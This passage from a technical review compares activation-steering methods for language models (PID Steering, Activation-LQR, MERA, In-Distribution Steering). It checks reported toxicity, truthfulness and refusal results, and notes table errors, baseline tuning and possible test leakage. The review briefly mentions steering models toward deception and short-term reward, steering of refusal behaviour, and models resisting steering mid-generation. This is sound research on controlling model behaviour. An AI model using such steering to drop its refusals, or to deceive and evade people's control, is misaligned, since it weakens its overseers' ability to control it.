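| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.6 (67.8) | 51.7 (67.1) | 48.5 (67.0) | 60.0 (65.1) | 52.1 (63.6) | 60.6 (65.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 (64.7) | 47.0 (67.0) | 58.1 (66.4) | 62.4 (59.6) | 63.0 (64.4) | 63.6 (65.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5 (71.7) | 53.9 (71.8) | 44.7 (72.3) | 58.9 (70.6) | 60.2 (70.1) | 63.8 (70.1) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 (78.8) | 55.8 (80.3) | 53.3 (80.2) | 71.6 (78.1) | 61.5 (75.9) | 76.3 (71.7) |
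| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 (82.8) | – | – | – | 78.5 (79.2) | 84.7 (75.4) |

Activation-LQR has the highest score on every model except the smallest, where it ties with Setpoint-PID. But on the two largest models, it loses about 7 points on MMLU. Skifstad and colleagues included MMLU to guard against overfitting to TruthfulQA's definition of truth, but they don't mention the losses when they discuss these results.

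Differences of a few points on MMLU mean little for the small models. For example, the unsteered Llama-3.2-1B scored 33.6% when tested with the toxicity runs and 29.6% when tested with the truthfulness runs. The two largest models scored nearly the same without steering both times, so their 7-point losses are probably real.

Which method better balances truthfulness against MMLU performance depends on the model. On Qwen-2.5-14B, ODESteer comes within 5 points of Activation-LQR on TruthfulQA and keeps almost all of the model's MMLU score. On Llama-3-8B, the two methods score about the same on TruthfulQA, but ODESteer loses 5 points on MMLU and Activation-LQR loses none.

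All the steering methods that learn from contrasting examples may also have been trained on the test questions. Skifstad and colleagues took true and false answers from the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA and tested the models on the open-ended part, which contains the same 817 questions. Their description of the setup doesn't mention holding any out. One vector per layer can't store hundreds of answers, but it could pick up the style of the benchmark's true answers, many of which deny a popular belief. A model steered to deny things more often would score higher on TruthfulQA without knowing more, and it might do worse on ordinary exam questions.

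#### Errors in the truthfulness table

The PID-AcT results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B are identical: 58.07 ± 1.36 overall, 62.96 ± 1.88 for truth and 92.26 ± 1.04 for informativeness. The Linear-AcT results are also identical for the two models, at 50.07 ± 1.58, 53.10 ± 1.74 and 94.29 ± 0.71 on the same measures. Two different models can't plausibly agree to two decimals on six averages and six spreads, so for each method the figures for at least one model are probably a copying error. The table doesn't show which model the figures belong to.

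Two of the Mean-AcT rows contain errors as well. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the overall score (55.81) is higher than the truth score (55.32), which is impossible because the overall score is the truth score multiplied by the percentage of informative answers. On Gemma-2-9B, 56.06% true and 86.10% informative should give about 48, but the table lists 53.87.

With the duplicated rows excluded, PID-AcT shows no general advantage over Mean-AcT in the table. It is about 3 points ahead on Llama-3.2-1B and about 3 points behind on Qwen-2.5-3B. It is also behind on Gemma-2-9B, whichever of Mean-AcT's inconsistent figures is right, and on Qwen-2.5-14B it does no better than the unsteered model. The errors do not affect Activation-LQR's scores, each of which matches the product of its two parts.

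### Who tuned the baselines

In both papers, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the settings for the methods they compared it with, and their own method performed better. This needn't involve bad faith, since researchers know their own method best and have more reason to keep adjusting it when its first results are poor.

On Llama-3-8B, Mean-AcT's toxicity was 1.21% in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues but 0.72% in those of Skifstad and colleagues. PID-AcT's was about the same in both, at 0.72% and 0.70%, so its lead over Mean-AcT nearly disappeared in the second set. On Gemma-2-2B, Mean-AcT's toxicity was also lower in the second set (0.50%, against 0.68% in the first), while PID-AcT's was higher (0.86%, against 0.51%).

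Results for activation addition varied even more. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, it reduced toxicity only from 4.17% to 3.96% and left MMLU at 53%. In the later paper, it reduced toxicity to 1.10% but also lowered MMLU from 55% to 36%. The two papers may have built their vectors from different examples, but they must also have used very different strengths. Neither result shows how activation addition performs at a sensible strength.

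Skifstad and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the settings. According to the text, they tuned every method for toxicity and word variety and kept perplexity and MMLU as "blind" checks. According to the notes to the toxicity tables, they chose the settings that reduced toxicity most while keeping perplexity within an acceptable margin. A perplexity of 376 fits only the account in the text. If they used perplexity to select settings for some methods, it was not a blind check for those methods.

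Differences in test procedure also make the papers harder to compare directly. Unsteered Gemma-2-2B has nearly the same toxicity in both (4.17% and 4.16%), but its perplexity is 6.7 in one and 9.0 in the other. Skifstad and colleagues discouraged repetition when they sampled text, which tends to raise perplexity. Only the changes in perplexity within each paper are therefore informative.

Each paper reports that its best controller did at least as well on refusal as the rival methods it tested, but the two papers used different judges, and neither compared PID Steering with Activation-LQR.

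### Other tests of the same ideas

Apart from the rerun by Skifstad and colleagues, there appears to be no independent replication of PID Steering, and none at all of Activation-LQR on language models. Later papers use the same toxicity test for other purposes. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports up to 43% less toxicity than sequential Linear-AcT on 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts. But in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, sequential Linear-AcT was weaker than sequential Mean-AcT on both models, so this result doesn't show that the newer method beats the best proportional method.

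The robot controller in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* provides some support for PID control with live measurements. A large constant coefficient kept the robot moving fast but made it fail more often in cluttered scenes, whereas the controller steered less when speed became harmful. In another experiment, a reinforcement-learning policy that started from the PID controller's coefficients completed 75% of its tasks, compared with 65% from a random start. These results are not evidence for PID-AcT, which uses fixed vectors.

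Weighting the training examples may help as much as improving the control law. *Steering by Influence* (2026) weights each example according to its estimated influence when computing the intervention. Methods with this weighting took nearly all the top places in its toxicity tests on Gemma and Llama models. PID-AcT and Activation-LQR weight all examples equally when they average activations, so they could adopt this weighting without changing their control laws.

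## From activation targets to behaviour: strength, overshoot and simpler adaptive rules

Setting λ to 2 in a steering method fixes a feature's strength inside the model, but the text depends on much else. A user therefore can't predict the text from λ the way they can predict roughly how a room will feel from a thermostat set to 20°C.

### How behaviour responds to strength

Skifstad and colleagues measured the response for everyday concepts. They built each feature direction from sentences about the concept and about unrelated subjects. At each setting of λ, they steered the model with Activation-LQR, generated 500 continuations of "Once upon a time", and used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether each was relevant to the concept.

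The share of relevant continuations depended on λ, but the relationship varied by concept. Sampling noise can explain only small differences, since 500 continuations give a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. The formula β* = λμ adjusts the target to each layer but doesn't ensure that λ = 2 has the same effect on two concepts. The distance μ depends on the experimenter's choice of example sentences, and some subjects fit the opening of a fairy tale better than others. A user therefore needs a separate curve for each concept, as with the strength α in activation addition. The experiment didn't include activation addition, so it can't show whether feedback makes the curves more alike.

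For many behaviours the curve is an inverted U, and in Bas and Novak's tests its height depended on the kind of behaviour. Archetypes, such as pirates and vegan advocates, and formatting habits reached the highest peaks. Personality traits and harmful tendencies such as deception peaked lower and declined sooner, and imitations of public figures did worst. The ranking was different in their later comparison with prompting, where personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100 and archetypes only 67.1. Bas and Novak may have used different strengths in the two analyses.

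Steering seems unable to reach some targets at any strength. Steering towards public figures scored 51.4, while telling the same model whom to imitate scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a disposition but does poorly at supplying knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life.

The location of the peak also depends on the training data. For the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked best at higher strengths. This may be partly because averaging over more examples cancels random differences and shortens the vector, so the same α gives a smaller push. The setpoint λμ also depends on that length, so it would shift with the number of examples too.

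*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports steady, monotonic shifts rather than a decline on five Llama and Qwen models, though it warns that excessive strength may cause degeneration. This is compatible with the studies that find a decline if the tested strengths lie below the peak. The peak can also depend on what the experimenter counts as success. In *Dr. No*, raising α on one benchmark kept increasing accuracy on unanswerable questions while reducing it on answerable ones, so the best α depends on how much each kind of question matters.

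### Overshoot and oversteering

Overshoot occurs in the activations and oversteering shows in the text, so either can happen without the other. Suppose the text stays coherent up to a feature strength of 6. If the setpoint is 4 and the strength briefly reaches 5, the controller overshoots without oversteering. If the setpoint is 10 and a unit-gain correction reaches it at the first layer, the controller oversteers without overshooting. A derivative term can't help in the second case because there is no overshoot to damp.

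Setpoint-PID clearly oversteered two small models, making their output nearly incoherent. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the activations also overshot, so an engineer can't tell from this result alone whether to change the gains or the setpoint.

Precise tracking helps when the setpoint is right and can hurt when it is wrong. Take prompts A and B from the earlier example, with feature strengths of 3 and −3. Let the quality of the text be 1 − (β − 4)²/16 for strengths between 0 and 8, and zero outside that range:

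| Target for the average | Quality with addition (A, B) | Quality with feedback (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44, 0.44 | 1, 1 |
| 8 | 0, 0.94 | 0, 0 |

With a target of 4, feedback brings both prompts to the best strength. With a target of 8, it steers both so strongly that the text is useless, while plain addition happens to leave prompt B at 5, close to the best strength.

This example assumes that both prompts have the same curve. If they don't, equal feature strengths won't produce equal behaviour, and feedback on feature strength loses much of its advantage. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the curves differ. When steered towards irrelevant content, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes breaks off, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the original question while the steering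 continues. A February version of the work, *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), reports that an instruction to self-monitor raised the rate of repeated attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, so a change to the prompt changed the effect of the steering. The experiment used open-loop steering, but a controller that regulates one feature would not act on the other features involved in the recovery either.

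A single intervention may also change behaviour in more than one way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) distinguishes two ways a confidence vector could make a model abstain less often. It could shift confidence from the abstention option to the concrete answers, or lower the confidence the model requires before answering. A controller that tracks only the confidence feature can't determine which happens.

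### Mechanistic error reduction with abstention

An adaptive rule needs no PID or LQR law. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, which appeared at ICML 2025, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) adjust the strength to the model's expected mistakes. Their method, mechanistic error reduction with abstention (MERA), trains a linear probe wᵀx at each layer to predict how wrong the answer will be. The training target is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. If the prediction exceeds a limit c, MERA applies the correction that LiSeCo uses for a score above its upper limit:

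u = (c − wᵀx) / ‖w‖² × w

If the prediction is already at or below c, u is zero.

The paper also prints the coefficient as max(0, (c − wᵀx)/‖w‖²), which has the wrong sign. This formula would leave predictions above the limit unchanged and raise those below it to the limit.

In control terms, the correction is the error times a gain of 1, with a dead band below the setpoint. Hedström and colleagues derive it from a constrained optimisation problem and do not mention setpoints or gains.

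#### A guarantee about answers

MERA's more important contribution is the way it chooses c. The experimenter tries K = 10 limits on N labelled questions that the probe has not seen, and accepts a limit only if accuracy rises by more than

b = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

where δ is the acceptable probability of a mistaken approval. With δ = 0.01 and N = 250, accuracy must rise by more than 12.3 percentage points. If no limit passes, MERA doesn't steer at all. Unlike the theorems about activations, this test concerns the model's answers.

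Strictly, the margin is too small for a change in accuracy. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality for scores between 0 and 1, but steering can change the score on a question by −1 (right to wrong) to 1 (wrong to right), which doubles the required margin. The published margin would probably still suffice if steering changed fewer than about 40% of the answers. Even with the correct margin, the guarantee covers only average accuracy on questions from the same source.

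The test also does not depend on feedback. An experimenter could apply it to ten values of a fixed α and get the same guarantee.

#### Results

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on five classification tasks, using six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They scored each method by its steering performance impact (SPI). Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% gives an SPI of 0.5, because it removes half the mistakes, while lowering it from 60% to 45% gives an SPI of −0.25, because it loses a quarter of the correct answers.

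MERA was tested on every combination of model and task and measured in two ways, which gives 60 results. Accuracy rose in 24 of them, stayed the same in 34 and fell slightly in two (an SPI of −0.01). By contrast, adding a fixed vector from a logistic probe reduced accuracy to zero in six cases. MERA's gains were largest on spam detection, with an SPI of up to 0.87. On the two sets of MMLU questions, only 3 of 24 results improved.

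Hedström and colleagues tested six models on yes-or-no questions. All six improved when the answer was read from the probabilities at the last prompt token, but only two improved when it was read from the generated text, which is what a user sees.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting the strength, because the fixed-strength baselines had no calibration test that could have switched them off, and the difference-in-means baseline steered one layer while MERA steered all of them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It steers three models towards admitting that they don't know an answer, either constantly or only when a probe detects the need. At strengths where the two methods had equal side effects, probe-switched steering increased abstention on uncertain mistakes by 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared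 with 25, 12 and 15 for constant steering. An on/off rule can therefore help without any proportional correction.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that a probe's direction will work for steering. When transferred to another model, a probe kept 89% to 96% of its above-chance accuracy score, but a steering vector had only 30% to 79% of the effect of that model's own vector. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites related failures, including concepts that researchers couldn't steer from any layer. In *Steering off Course* (2025), many models showed no improvement under the steering methods tested, so a better rule for setting the strength would be of little use for them.

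*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* tested MERA on toxicity, with mixed results. MERA consistently improved on an older method with a fixed strength. Against the same method with the paper's adaptive scaling added, MERA did about as well on Gemma-2-2B but gave a worse balance of toxicity and MMLU accuracy on the other models, especially two Qwen models. MERA was a competitor to the paper's own method, so it may have been tuned less carefully.

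### In-Distribution Steering

A fixed setpoint gives every token the same feature strength, even though strength varies across the target examples. If their strengths range from 2 to 6, holding every token at 4 may produce a pattern that none of the examples has. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the steering strength based on the spread of the target examples.

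IDS collects activations from the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. It keeps the directions that account for 40% of the variation and measures distance from the average, scaled by the examples' spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). It sets the radius ε of the allowed region to include 95% of the examples. At each token, and at every layer where the steering vector separates the two groups well, IDS chooses the largest strength s that keeps the activation in this region.

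Let d be the activation's deviation from the target average and m the steering vector, both in units of spread. The condition ‖d + s m‖² ≤ ε² is quadratic in s, and its larger solution is

s = −mᵀd / ‖m‖² + √(ε² − q²) / ‖m‖

where q is the length of the part of d perpendicular to m. If q exceeds ε, no strength reaches the region, and IDS uses only the first term.

The first term is an error times a gain of 1. It moves the activation to the point on its steering line nearest the target average. The second term pushes it on to the far edge of the region. Suppose the target average is (4, 0), the spread is 1 in both directions, m = (1, 0) and ε = 2.45:

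| Activation before steering | First coordinate afterwards |
|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 6.45 |
| (−3, 2) | 5.4 |
| (−3, 3) | 4 |

IDS is thus a setpoint correction with a setpoint that moves. An activation that is unusual in other respects gets a milder target.

Despite its name, IDS does not guarantee that activations stay in distribution. An activation can pass the test and still be far outside the distribution in the directions that account for the other 60% of the variation. IDS also derives the region from activations at the ends of prompts, but applies it to generated tokens as well.

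#### Results and the missing baseline

Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with activation addition at strengths of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA's formula, which they applied to a difference-in-means vector. GPT-4.1 judged whether open-ended answers showed the target behaviour. The table gives the average SPI over six models, with the average perplexity in parentheses:

| Task | Addition, 1 | Addition, 1.5 | MERA formula | IDS |
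|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.06 (4.2) | 0.06 (4.2) | 0.27 (4.8) | 0.25 (4.5) |
| Short-term reward | 0.05 (3.6) | 0.09 (3.6) | 0.49 (3.7) | 0.52 (3.9) |
| Refusal | 0.84 (5.1) | 0.66 (5.9) | −0.22 (14.5) | 0.86 (5.8) |

MERA's formula did about as well as IDS on the first two tasks and failed on the third. Perplexity reached 27.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, and one answer from Gemma-2-2B broke down into repeated fragments. Vogels and colleagues had chosen the limit on the spam dataset and reused it for every task, without running MERA's calibration test for each one. The result is therefore weak evidence about MERA as its inventors designed it, but it is a good example of oversteering without overshoot, because the formula moves any activation on the wrong side of the limit exactly to the limit at each steered layer.

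On the refusal task, a constant strength of 1 was almost as effective as IDS and had lower perplexity on all six models. IDS was much more effective on the other two tasks, perhaps because it steered more. On Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over layers and tokens was between 0.12 and 0.33, depending on the task, compared with 0.08 for addition at strength 1. Testing a constant strength with the same average would show how much the adaptation contributes.

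IDS can also hurt performance where a fixed vector does not. On MMLU, Qwen-2.5-7B lost about half of its correct answers with IDS (an SPI of −0.49), while both fixed strengths helped slightly. A calibration test like MERA's would probably have switched IDS off in this case.

### When a control description is more than a name

*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of control theory for language models, lists MERA under "optimal steering", but this label doesn't change MERA's formula. LiSeCo uses the same correction, derived from control theory, so the control terms may just be new names for adaptive rules.

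Defenders of the framing can reply that a good theory should reveal that different methods share a form. Minorsky also started from what helmsmen already did, and his theory was useful because it showed designers which terms an automatic system needed. Similarly, describing ablation as feedback with a gain of 1 suggests how to make its strength adjustable.

A control description counts as more than a name if it provides at least one of the following:

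- a new intervention, which the earlier rules would not have produced
- a prediction that an experiment could refute
- a limit on strength, error or damage that the user knows before deployment
- a tuning rule that saves search

The table applies these criteria to the four methods with a control description. It includes MERA and IDS for comparison:

| Method | New intervention | Prediction that could fail | Limit known in advance | Less search |
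|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID Steering | integral and derivative terms | useful range of K_i | not in general | starting values only |
| Setpoint-PID | integral of live errors | none specific | none | no |
| Activation-LQR | direction that accounts for later layers | planning reduces side effects | only for a different controller | gains, but not cost weights |
| LiSeCo | dead band between two limits | none about text | probe score | no |
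| MERA | same correction as LiSeCo | accuracy will not fall | average accuracy, with a corrected margin | ten candidates per task |
| IDS | setpoint that varies with the input | text stays plausible | distance in the retained directions | one setting for all tasks |

PID Steering has the strongest evidence from predictions. Nguyen and colleagues calculated an integral gain for Gemma-2-9B-it that fell within the useful range in their sweep, although it could have been wrong by a factor of ten. However, the useful range might reflect the intervention's total strength rather than settling.

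Setpoint-PID does worst on the list. It accumulates live errors, which is new, but Skifstad and colleagues derived no gains or limits for it. In fairness, it was only meant as a baseline.

The main argument for Activation-LQR is that its steering directions depend on the Jacobians of later layers, so adjusting α would not produce them. It also achieves low toxicity while mostly keeping perplexity in a range where the text is readable. The prediction that planning reduces side effects still needs to be tested against the simpler baseline without planning.

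Of the four control methods, only LiSeCo has an exact limit, and that limit covers only a probe's score. Critics can object that the same algebra follows from elementary geometry, but the control formulation is what led LiSeCo's developers to look for such a limit.

MERA and IDS meet several of the criteria without control theory. In IDS, Vogels and colleagues used the same settings for all models and tasks, which saves more search than any gain formula for PID Steering has so far. But they chose to keep 40% of the variation, and they got the best results between 30% and 42% in their tests on Gemma-2-2B, so the setting may partly reflect tuning on the same tasks.

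The control description can also make useful options easy to miss. Cheng (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, notes that intervening after detecting a deviation is often too late, and proposes going back to correct the tokens that have already gone wrong. This is possible because a language model can delete its last twenty tokens, say, and write them again. A heater can't take back the heat it has supplied, so a standard controller has to work around a delayed measurement, for instance with a lower gain.
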